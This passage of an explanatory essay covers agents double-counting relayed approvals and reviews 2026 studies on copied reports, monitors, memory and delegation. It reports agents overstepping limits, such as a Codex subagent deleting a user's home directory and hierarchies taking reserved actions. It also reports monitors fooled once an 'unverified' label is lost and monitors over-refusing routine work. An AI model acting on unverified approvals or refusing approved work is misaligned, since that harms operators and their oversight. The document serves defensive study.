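The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and engineers choose it to make P as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to 1, A's variance stays at 4 no matter how many times ship B sends the estimate back.

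*Covariance intersection* is a cautious way to combine estimates. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) explain in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that it never understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate, however the original estimates are correlated, as long as they did not understate their own uncertainty. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends it when the correlations are unknown, because treating such estimates as independent leads to overconfidence.

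Covariance intersection wastes independent evidence. If ship B had seen the buoy itself with the same accuracy, the correct variance would be 2, but covariance intersection would still give 4. It improves on the best single estimate only when the estimates are accurate in different respects, for example when one ship knows the buoy's distance well and another knows its direction.

An agent that can't trace its approvals could be similarly cautious by averaging the strength of its messages instead of adding it. Four messages, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would then count as one, and the probability would stay at 0.31. For yes-or-no claims this is only a rule of thumb, without the guarantee that covariance intersection provides for numerical estimates. Averaging would also leave the probability at 0.31 after two independent messages, when it should be 0.64, so the agent might refuse or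 delay work that the operator had approved.

Tracing only some of the messages can still narrow the range. If the agent discovers that the ticket and the log entry both came from the handoff, but doesn't know where the second subagent's reply came from, it has at most two independent messages, and the highest probability it can justify falls from 0.97 to 0.64.

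## Whether language models count copies as confirmations

An agent that knows it has read four copies of one message should be no more confident than if it had read the message once. In 2026 several research groups tested whether language models follow this rule, and the results depended heavily on the model. Some models accepted most false claims after seeing three reprints of one report, while others calculated almost exactly the probability that Bayes' rule requires.

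All these tests concern factual claims, such as where someone was born or when a town was founded. No model was asked whether it had permission to act, so the results may not carry over to relayed approvals. Most of the models were also small or fairly old by late 2026. The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Three reprints of one claim

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models claims about invented people, which the models could not have learned about in training. Each claim came with one or more reports from invented news outlets, and the model had to answer "true" or "false". The models were Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on a local computer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

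| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Adding two reprints from other outlets raised phi4's acceptance rate from 21% to 90%. It changed its answer from "false" to "true" on 55 claims and never from "true" to "false". Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed little, but only because it already accepted nearly every claim after a single report.

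An editor who reprints a story may have checked it first, which could justify a small rise. It can hardly justify one as large as phi4's, because identical wording strongly suggests copying. The two small models also accepted fewer claims when the number of copies increased further. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, or 61% if phi4's answers that were cut off before a verdict are excluded.

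The outlets' names had a large effect on the small models. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. When the researchers attributed identical reports to three famous outlets, Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because rival organisations would not normally publish the same text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording. It accepted all the claims when the three reports used different words, compared with 76% when the reports were identical. Sensitivity to wording is a weak defence against a planted claim, because anyone with a language model can reword a report in seconds.

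Having to choose between "true" and "false" does not explain the models' results. When they could also answer "unsure", phi4 gave that answer for about two-thirds of the claims after one report, but accepted 96% of them after three copies.

### When only the citation links change

The models in that experiment had to infer copying from the text. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) instead told models which page cited which. They wrote 100 questions about fictional subjects, each with five web pages that agreed on the answer. In one case, every page dates the founding of the town of Veramoor to 1204, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Other original sources included a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit and a piece of satire.

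For 96 of the questions, the researchers also wrote a matched control in which at least two independent primary records supported the same answer. They counted an answer as an error if it presented a claim with a weak origin as established fact. Another language model classified the answers, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with one another on which answers contained this error.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, made the error in 96 of the 100 cases. Five of the twelve models made it in 5 cases or fewer. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of the controls, so they were not rejecting everything. The six models with the most errors usually justified their errors by citing agreement among several sources.

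The five careful models seemed to be tracing claims to their origins. To check this, Jiao and colleagues made 100 new pairs of cases in which every page had the same neutral style, like a register entry. The citations all led to a single origin in one case of each pair and to two independent origins in the other. The two cases had the same claim, page order and number of links, and their text differed only in two citation links.

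The table shows how many claims, out of 100, each model called established.

| Model | First test: weak origin | Paired test: one shared origin | Paired test: two independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
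| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly responded to the links. So did a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately. It called 18 of the shared-origin claims established, compared with 99 of the independent ones. GPT-4o gave the same verdict in all 200 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made almost no errors on the first test, but in the paired test they accepted more than half of the claims that had a single origin. A low error rate on the first test can mislead because many of the origins there were visibly weak, so a model could avoid the error by discounting the forum poster's obvious guess, without following the citations. When the researchers added a sentence to the neutral origin pages describing the figure as a personal guess, no model called more than 4 of 100 claims established, even when the claims had two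 independent origins.

False reports seldom come with such an admission. Neither Curveball's reports nor the message in the database example included one, so a model that catches only reports that are labeled as guesses would probably miss both.

The paired test does not prove that GPT-4o overlooked the shared origin. One neutral register entry might be enough evidence on its own, so a second need not change the verdict. Claude Opus 4.8 applied a much higher standard and accepted only half of the claims with two origins. The gap between the two columns is therefore a better measure of a model's use of the links than either column alone.

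The error rates also depend on which model wrote the cases. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the first test, and GPT-5.5 helped screen it. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote further cases, the five careful models made no errors, but GPT-4o-mini's error rate fell from 96% to less than half.

Jiao and colleagues also tested the models on 20 documented incidents of circular reporting and copying, including the wrong release year for the Casio watch. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus 4.8 presented one. For ten of the incidents, they then added the unsourced Wikipedia edit in which the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still accepted seven of the ten, treating the edit as another source that agreed. Claude Opus 4.8's low count is partly because it recalled, in several cases, that the claim had been debunked.

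Some models could identify a shared origin but did not take it into account in their answers. When asked for the origins in the paired test, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the single origin in 91 of 100 cases, yet when it answered the question itself, it called 89 of those 100 claims established. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a similar gap between checking and using evidence. In logic puzzles, the models adopted 93–100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A test of whether a model can recognise a copy may therefore overestimate how well the model will handle one.

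### Comparing models with the exact probability

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured how much weight a model gave to each report, which a verdict such as "established" doesn't show. It used constructed cases in which the correct probability can be calculated.

In each case, two sources make three reports each on a yes-or-no question, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. Each source has its own view of the answer, which may be wrong, and each of its reports may garble that view. If the reports never garble it, they are effectively copies and their correlation is 1. If the source's view is always right and only the reports go wrong, their errors are independent and the correlation is 0. The models received all these figures in the prompt, including the starting probability, and had to give the probability that the answer was yes.

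The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The third column gives the correct probability when the answer in all six reports is yes and the starting probability is 50%.

| Correlation | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Correct probability if all six say yes | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 98% | 3.91 |
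| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 78% | 2.91 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. The formula for the effective number of reports gives slightly higher weights (1.88 and 1.36) in the middle rows.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol needed no special instruction. Claude's answers were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but two of 2,976 cases, and GPT's were in all but one. In a separate check, both models treated a reworded copy almost exactly like a verbatim one.

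Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. At a correlation of 1, it counted three copies as nearly three independent reports, and Gemma 3, an older open-weight model, counted them as about five and a half. GPT-6 Luna gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserves. Its answers stayed close to the starting probability and often repeated it.

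These differences may partly reflect how the researchers ran the models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could reason before answering, while the researchers had turned reasoning off for the other two. Claude Haiku 5.5 could still write out its working in the answer, and when it was allowed to, it gave the correct probability in 375 of 998 cases. When the prompt told it to write only the answer, it was correct in 75.

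The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, matched the exact probability in all 998 cases when given the full figures. When Shao and colleagues withheld the correlation and described the dependence only in words, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 of those cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Neither model could have calculated the exact probability without the correlation. But an agent that reads four messages about an approval will rarely know how correlated they are, so the perfect scores show only that these models can do the calculation when the correlation is supplied.

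### Votes, discussion and review

Two studies found that false claims often survived in groups of agents, even though the agents might have corrected one another's mistakes. The first, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, used 1,090 rumours about six news events. The researchers arranged truthful posts so that they suggested a rumour without establishing it. In one feed, reports of hostages in a Sydney café appeared alongside a count of 13 people, and an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages.

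On average, individual models accepted the rumours about 70–74% of the time. The researchers then had five copies of a model read the same feed separately and vote. Depending on the group of models, the majority still accepted 60–75% of the rumours. A judge that could read the feed and all five reports accepted 58–70%.

The vote added little, as expected when five copies of a model read the same posts. The judge in this experiment was a small open-weight model, and a better one might have caught more of the errors. The 14 models that read the feeds were also older or smaller, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

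The second study, *When Truth Is Distributed*, used newer models and let the agents talk to one another. Each agent in a group of five knew only part of a story about an object that somebody had moved several times, and the group had to work out where the object ended up. Two agents knew about the last move. In the deceptive version of each story, one of them gave a false account while the other told the truth.

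The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. When all the agents were honest, a majority found the right location in 72.5% of the runs. With one deceiver, a majority of the four honest agents found it in 14.2%. About half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location, and the rest without agreement on any location.

Discussion mostly strengthened whichever account was dominant at the start. The second of three rounds was supposed to include a check on whether sources were independent. By the third round, the three agents that had no information about the last move endorsed the deceiver's account in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's account in 25%.

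In another test, which used only GPT-5.5, the deceiver left before the discussion. The remaining agents found the right location in 93 of 120 stories when it left without giving an account, and in 37 when it gave its false account first. In the last round, 273 honest agents still referred to the false account, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion.

This was a harder problem than recognising a copy, because the agents had to choose between two witnesses who disagreed. In a third of the stories, the deceiver claimed to know of a later move that never happened. An agent that assumed everyone was honest could reasonably have believed the claim. The results therefore show how well a false report can survive discussion, but they don't isolate the effect of repetition.

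Adding three observers with no first-hand knowledge of the story cut the number of false majorities by 90%. It also reduced the number of correct majorities, so more groups ended up undecided. Indecision is a problem if the work is urgent, but it is much better than false agreement when the next step is to delete a database.

### Which warnings and data help

The best remedy depends on the model. Metales and colleagues tried adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. They also tried a table that listed each report's original source, with no instructions on how to use it. The figures below are again the share of false claims each model accepted.

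| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies and the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies and the table | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Neither addition made a clear difference to phi4. The table affected Llama 3.2's answers, but the note did not. Both strongly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it overcorrected. It rejected every claim that came with the note, including the true ones, when its acceptance rate should have fallen only to about 64%, the same as for one report. When it could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim, a more sensible response to one unverified source.

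Gemini 2.5 Pro's caution also makes it vulnerable to sabotage, because a false note saying that independent reports share a source could make it reject a true claim. A false note saying that copies were independent had no significant effect on any of the four models.

Some models need to be told how strong the evidence is, because they often misjudge it from the citation links alone. In 30 of the LaunderBench cases, GPT-4o-mini made 22 errors when the prompt listed all the citation links, 6 when the prompt named the origins, and none when the prompt classified the evidence, for example as resting on one unverified source. Such a label can also work when one model passes it to another. An ordinary editor's note on one of the pages, warning that the figure was unverified, reduced errors to 4% or less in all twelve models. But GPT-4o-mini missed that warning in 28 of 100 cases when the researchers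 stopped asking how well established the answer was.

Telling a model to count each source once can make its estimates less accurate. Shao and colleagues instructed models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were copies, this cut Claude Haiku 5.5's typical error from about 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports had independent errors, the same instruction made the models discard good evidence, which raised Claude Haiku 5.5's error from 12 points to 21 and the errors of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol from almost zero to 21. A note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm, but it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 much less when the reports were copies.

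Letting an agent answer "uncertain" may also help. In the study of rumours, the researchers combined this option with a warning that appeared whenever software found that no single post directly supported the claim. The combination raised accuracy by 11–29 percentage points on the original feeds and by 6–14 points on versions with fictional names. Some of this improvement may have come from general caution, since rumours made up 158 of the 238 claims and an agent that accepted no claims would have been right 66% of the time. With the warning, the four models scored 68–77% on the fictional versions and less on the originals.

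For models that ignore notes, removing the copies before the model sees them works better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and used software to keep only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 9% when the other reports were reprints, and from 67% to 14% when a language model had reworded them. The result for reprints is somewhat inflated, because the same software had originally identified them. The filter also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by about 2 percentage points for phi4 and about 10 for Llama 3.2.

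Comparing the reports' text caught none of the reworded copies, so the researchers also checked how many new names, dates and figures each report added. This second check caught most of the rewrites by language models, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, since journalists usually add details of their own.

The filter hardly helps a model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts a claim after one report. It also fails when two sources agree on a lie without copying each other. In a test, phi4 accepted 62% of such claims without the filter and 61% with it.

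## Keeping the grade attached as a claim passes between agents

Notes, labels and filters help only if they reach the agent that acts. In a chain of agents, each handoff is usually a new summary, which can keep a claim but drop whatever showed how far to trust it, including any source or information grade.

Suppose the planning agent in the database example writes an honest note about the message in the shared channel, and three later steps shorten it.

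| Step | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | "UNVERIFIED: someone wrote in the shared channel that the operator is happy for the old customer database to go" | |
| Summary | "The operator approved deleting the old customer database, according to the channel. Not yet confirmed." | The approval became the main statement, with the warning after it |
| Memory entry | "Operator approved deleting old customer database (per channel)" | The warning disappeared |
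| Task for the deleting agent | "Delete the old customer database. This is authorized." | The source disappeared |

Each version plausibly shortens the one before. The deleting agent cannot tell the last version from an instruction based on a verified approval. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss in web searches. The searching agent may be uncertain about its query or results, but the next component usually receives only the query, the results and the answer.

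### What happens when "unverified" disappears

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how this loss affects a safety monitor, a model that approves or refuses actions that other agents propose. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be legitimate only with verified authorization, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. The monitor saw each action with four versions of a note. One version made no claim about authorization, one attributed a claim to the planning agent and marked it "(UNVERIFIED)", one stated only "this action is authorized", and one made the same statement but marked it "VERIFIED".

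The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Status removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | >99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | >99% | 100% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so these monitors treated a bare claim of authorization much like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B instead approved almost nothing without a claim and almost everything with one, even when the claim was labeled unverified. Only five of the eleven monitors responded clearly to the label.

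Hu removed the planning agent's name along with the label, so the missing name could explain part of the rise. A separate test suggests that the label mattered more, at least for Qwen2.5-14B. That model approved 87% of the risky actions when the note described the authorization only as "requester-reported", and 16% when the note used the word "UNVERIFIED".

A visible warning also made monitors refuse legitimate work. Hu included 16 routine requests, such as restarting a test server that was returning errors. The unverified label cut Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for these from 70% to 40%. When Hu instructed monitors to accept only verified authorization, losing the label no longer had an effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but it had a larger effect in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same instruction, Llama-3.1-8B began refusing many routine requests even when the note marked their authorization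 as verified.

### How often the status gets lost

Hu tested whether ordinary rewriting removes the status by having two stronger models examine 60 summaries and 250 memory notes. The summarizers lost it completely in 10–13% of summaries, most of them from the smallest model. Memory compressors, which shorten information for storage, lost it in 36–90% of their notes. Llama-3.1-8B never lost it in 12 summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes, so the task mattered as well as the model.

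Hu then connected a summarizer, a memory compressor and a monitor in a full pipeline.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, label intact | Risky actions approved, after the pipeline | Routine requests refused, label intact | Routine requests refused, after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

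The lost label does not explain the whole rise. The pipeline also changed the notes' length and tone, and sometimes dropped the claim of authorization altogether. In the first test, Qwen2.5-14B had approved 75% of the risky actions when the note made no such claim, so dropping the claim could also have made the model less cautious.

A better summarizer kept the wording about a claim's status in 98% of cases instead of 59%, but approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 percentage points, to 43–48%. The summaries often stated the authorization first and put "Verification not available" at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

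Most of Hu's models were small or old by late 2026, but newer ones have the same problem. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared histories in which a user stated something with histories in which only a tool, a document or an assistant stated it. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with seven ways of writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other combination avoided this only because it stored no claims from sources without authority. The average rate of such errors was 18%, from 5% for GPT-5.5 to 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

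In a version of the test that required models to keep the claim, telling them to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement cut the rate from 56% to 10%. In a complete system, saved authority labels reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

An agent can also write an approval it doesn't have into its own notes. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of room for their full history. Two small open-weight models wrote unsupported approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries, with no attacker involved. In 18 of the 42 cases Chu traced, the agent had seen the approval being withdrawn. In 21, it had relied on a comment such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" from someone with no power to approve.

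These errors were rare but affected later actions. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu chose to pool the first set's results only after seeing them.

### Attaching a label to the summary

The LaunderBench study tested whether a model's judgment of a claim's origin is preserved in a handoff. Jiao and colleagues had each of four models read web pages that all relied on one weak origin and write a short briefing. The same model then answered a question using only its briefing. In another version, the model also labeled the evidence as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown, and it received this label with the briefing when it answered.

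The table shows the results for 100 weak claims.

| Model | Weak origins it recognised | Called established, briefing only | Called established, with its own label | Called established, with Claude Opus 4.8's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified almost all the weak origins when asked but usually left that judgment out of its briefing. Attaching its own label largely fixed the problem. GPT-4o-mini improved much less because most of its labels were wrong. With Claude Opus 4.8's labels, all correct, the four models also accepted every claim in the 96 control cases, which had independent sources.

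The models followed wrong labels as closely as correct ones. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels for all four models, it marked 41 of the weak claims as independently supported. The models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers based on those wrong labels, and in none of the 236 answers where the label was correct. An error by the agent that writes the label can therefore mislead every agent after it.

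That makes the choice of labeller important. Jiao and colleagues tested 20 models as labellers, and nine labelled every weak claim and every control correctly, including inexpensive models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral-7B caught all 100 weak claims and would have had a perfect score on a test that used only those, but it called nearly everything weak and got only one of the 96 controls right.

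Jiao and colleagues used one claim per handoff and prompted the answering model to take the label into account. They did not test deliberately falsified labels.

### Free text compared with a fixed field

A fixed field works better than free text mainly because software can copy it unchanged. Jiao and colleagues presented the same record as JSON, a standard format for named fields, and as an English sentence that software filled in from a template. With either format, the four models did not call any of the weak claims established, and they accepted all 384 controls. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the warning in its own words, the four models still did not call any weak claim established, but they accepted only 344 controls because Opus's text sometimes added doubts that the evidence did not justify.

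A fixed format offers little protection if another model rewrites it. Hu tested whether a claim's unverified status survived one summarizing step in several formats. Llama-3.1-8B preserved the status every time in prose but only 10% of the time in a JSON field. Qwen2.5-7B preserved it 20–25% of the time in prose and 85–88% in JSON. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) reports a similar advantage for exact copying. An order to stop survived in all 120 runs when the next agent received it directly, but in only about 66% when the handoff put a deadline first or left the unresolved approval to a later agent.

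Free text is still useful for explanations that don't fit any field, such as why the planning agent thinks "the old customer database" might mean a test copy. The agents can rewrite that explanation as long as software carries the verification status separately.

### Whether limits on authority survive delegation

Agents can also lose the limits on what a user approved when they hand off a task. In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason for testing whether such limits survive delegation. The test used 600 office tasks in which no one tried to deceive the agents. Each task asked for some preparation, such as drawing up a batch of payments, and reserved certain actions, such as issuing them, for the user's later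 approval.

Averaged over five models, a single agent took reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks and a network of equal agents in 0.7%. Hierarchies, in which supervisors delegated work to subordinates, took them in 11.7%, although they also completed more of the required work. Their rate rose from 2.7% with one level of delegation to 19.8% with three. The larger hierarchies also had more agents, handoffs and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the rise.

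Limits that disappeared usually did so at the first handoff, even in the deepest hierarchies. Supervisors had to use a template with a heading for the user's authorization limits, but they wrote the text beneath it themselves, so a limit could still be left out.

The effect of a lost limit depended on which model acted next. GPT-5.6 Sol often dropped limits when it delegated work but rarely took reserved actions itself. In hierarchies of only Sol agents, the rate of unauthorized actions was 1.0%. When Sol delegated to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%.

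Lost limits do not explain all the violations, however. In three-level hierarchies, Qwen3.7 Plus took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the model that judged the handoffs found a lost or weakened limit in only 1.3%. In most of the tasks with violations, the agents probably received the limit and broke it anyway, so limits would need to be enforced even if they were recorded perfectly.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the limits. In the first, a separate model turned the user's original request into rules for each tool and stored them outside the chain, and a monitor checked every call against them. In the second, each agent passed the rules to the next and could tighten but not loosen them.

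| Team of Sol and Nano agents | Unauthorized actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 12.5% | 94.2% |
| Checks against the original request | 2.0% | 89.7% |
| Rules passed down the chain | 0.0% | 57.9% |

Passing the rules down the chain stopped the violations but blocked about half of the calls the work required. The delegating agents could not foresee what later agents would need, so they made the rules too strict. Checking against the original request interfered with the work much less. The completion figures are somewhat optimistic, because the experiment automatically granted permission whenever the monitor asked for the user's confirmation.

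### What the record should contain

These results suggest keeping one record of each claim outside the agents' summaries and putting a reference to it in every handoff. For the database example, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The operator approved deleting the old customer database |
| Origin | One message in the shared channel, with its identifier and time; writer unknown |
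| How the origin knew | Unknown |
| Relays | Planning agent (handoff and ticket), second subagent, log |
| Source reliability | F: cannot be judged |
| Information credibility | 6: cannot be judged |
| Independent origins | 1 |
| Verification status | Unverified; nobody has asked the operator |
| Scope and expiry | Not stated |

Software can fill in the message's identifier, the time and the relays. A person or a model has to assess reliability and credibility, and must be able to answer "unknown" instead of guessing. A relay should be able to add itself to the list of relays but not change earlier entries. The verification status should change only when somebody checks with the operator, and the record should then show who checked and when. The second subagent could still write "confirmed" in the log, but the status would remain "unverified".

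The list of relays needs to show who received the claim from whom. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each delegation point to the one before it, so that investigators can trace an action back to the authority behind it. If the handoff, the ticket, the reply and the log entry all carry the original message's identifier, software can also count one origin instead of four. Jiao and colleagues added a count of independent sources to their record after noticing that the record could not describe one genuine source that other pages repeat.

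Scope and expiry matter because an approval may cover only one database or one evening. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing safety rules with a scope, a version number, an expiry time and a digital signature that lets software detect later changes. The same design would suit approvals, although a valid signature doesn't show that an entry is true.

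A single record also makes an approval easier to withdraw. The operator can change one entry, and every agent that looks it up will see the change, whereas copies in old summaries would still show the approval as valid. This works only if agents consult the record before they act, and even then a false statement elsewhere in the text may still influence them. In Chu's experiments, adding the true permissions to a summary only partly overcame a false approval that Chu had planted in it.

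Correcting the agent's memory itself was more effective in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026). Agents whose memories contained false claims of authority took unauthorized actions in 99% of trials. When the researchers replaced those memories with an exact record of the permissions, the agents did so in 1 of 390 trials.

A record can trace a claim only as far back as the system's own logs. If two employees heard about the approval from the same colleague in person and each posted a message, software would count two origins because the messages have different identifiers. The number in the record is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent origins behind the logged messages.

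## Why agreement among reports does not create authority

Suppose the deleting agent traces the message in the shared channel and learns that the company's head of engineering wrote it. Two colleagues also heard her say, on separate occasions, that the old customer database could be deleted. The agent can now be almost certain that she approved the deletion. But the company may let only its data protection officer approve the deletion of customer records, and the head of engineering may have since withdrawn her approval. More reports that she approved it would not show whether she had the authority to do so or whether her approval still stands.

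### What an agent needs to know about an approval

| Question | What settles it | What could be wrong in the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody give the approval? | Messages, witnesses and logs | An agent misread an earlier discussion |
| Was that person entitled to give it? | The company's rules on who may approve what | Only the data protection officer may approve deleting customer data |
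| Does it cover this action now? | The wording of the approval and later events | She meant a test copy, or changed her mind when a backup failed |

Tracing and grading reports mainly helps an agent find out whether somebody gave the approval. A report can also be evidence of whether that person was entitled to give it, for example if a staff handbook lists who may delete customer data. But a tenth message about what the head of engineering said adds no evidence that the head of engineering had that authority.

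Extra reports can add very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is 95% sure that she gave the approval, 80% sure that she was entitled to give it if she did, and 80% sure that such an approval would cover this database tonight. The probability that the agent has a valid approval is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.61. If further reports made the agent certain that she gave the approval, that probability would rise only to 0.64.

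Even when nobody doubts that an approval is real, it often doesn't cover the action taken. In the Codex incident, the user had asked for a cleanup and was entitled to, but the subagent deleted files far outside the directory the request covered.

Agreement also cannot give people the authority to approve an action, even though it can help establish the facts that analysts usually investigate. If ten dock workers independently see a ship at the pier, it is almost certainly there. But an agent still has no approval for a deletion when ten engineers with no authority over customer data independently say it is fine, because the agent has only learned their opinions.

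*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 80 papers on the security of AI agents, similarly divides an agent's work into forming beliefs, forming an intention and receiving permission from the system. It found that existing defences concentrate on beliefs and intentions and neglect permission.

Their proposal nevertheless lets belief influence permission. It multiplies trust in the agent's beliefs by trust in its intention, then divides the result by the risk of the action. The system lets the agent act if this ratio is high, asks the user if it is moderate, and refuses if it is low.

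Suppose the system refuses when the ratio is below 1 and lets the agent act when it is above 1.5. Suppose also that trust in the intention is 0.9, the risk is 0.5, and trust in the belief equals the probability of approval. The correct probability given four copies of one message is 0.31, so the ratio is about 0.6 and the system refuses. If the agent mistakes the copies for independent reports, the probability is 0.97, the ratio is about 1.7, and the system lets the agent delete the database without asking anyone. The ratio could be a useful extra check on an agent that already has permission, but it is a poor way to decide whether the agent has permission.

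### The trust ceiling for relays

A trust ceiling is the most trust an agent may give a relayed claim, however often the claim is repeated. Under this ceiling, a relayed approval can't be better evidence than the message the relay received, unless the relay has checked the claim or knows something about it independently. It also can't carry more authority than the relay has.

The planning agent in the database example has no power to approve deletions. Its handoff can establish at most that somebody reports an approval, and the same is true of the ticket, the second subagent's reply and the log entry. The deleting agent can still act on these reports by looking for the backups, preparing the command and asking the operator for a decision. It shouldn't run the command until somebody entitled to approve it has done so.

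A trust ceiling applies even to an honest and careful relay. A bank clerk may believe a man who says his sister wants her account closed, but will still ask for her signature. If four relatives say the same, the clerk will be more certain of what the sister wants but will still need her signature.

A principal can raise the limit on what a relay can approve by delegating authority to it. For example, the operator might tell the deleting agent that the planning agent may approve the deletion of test databases. The planning agent's approval would then be enough to delete a test database, but not one that holds customer records. The deleting agent has to learn of this delegation from the operator or from settings that only the operator can change, because there would be no limit if a relay could establish its own authority by announcing it.

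### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI sets such a ceiling in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). The document's fundamental rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, and then by easily overridden defaults. The lowest level, "No Authority", contains the model's own earlier messages, tool outputs, and quoted or untrusted text. A model should ignore instructions at this level "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority" to them.

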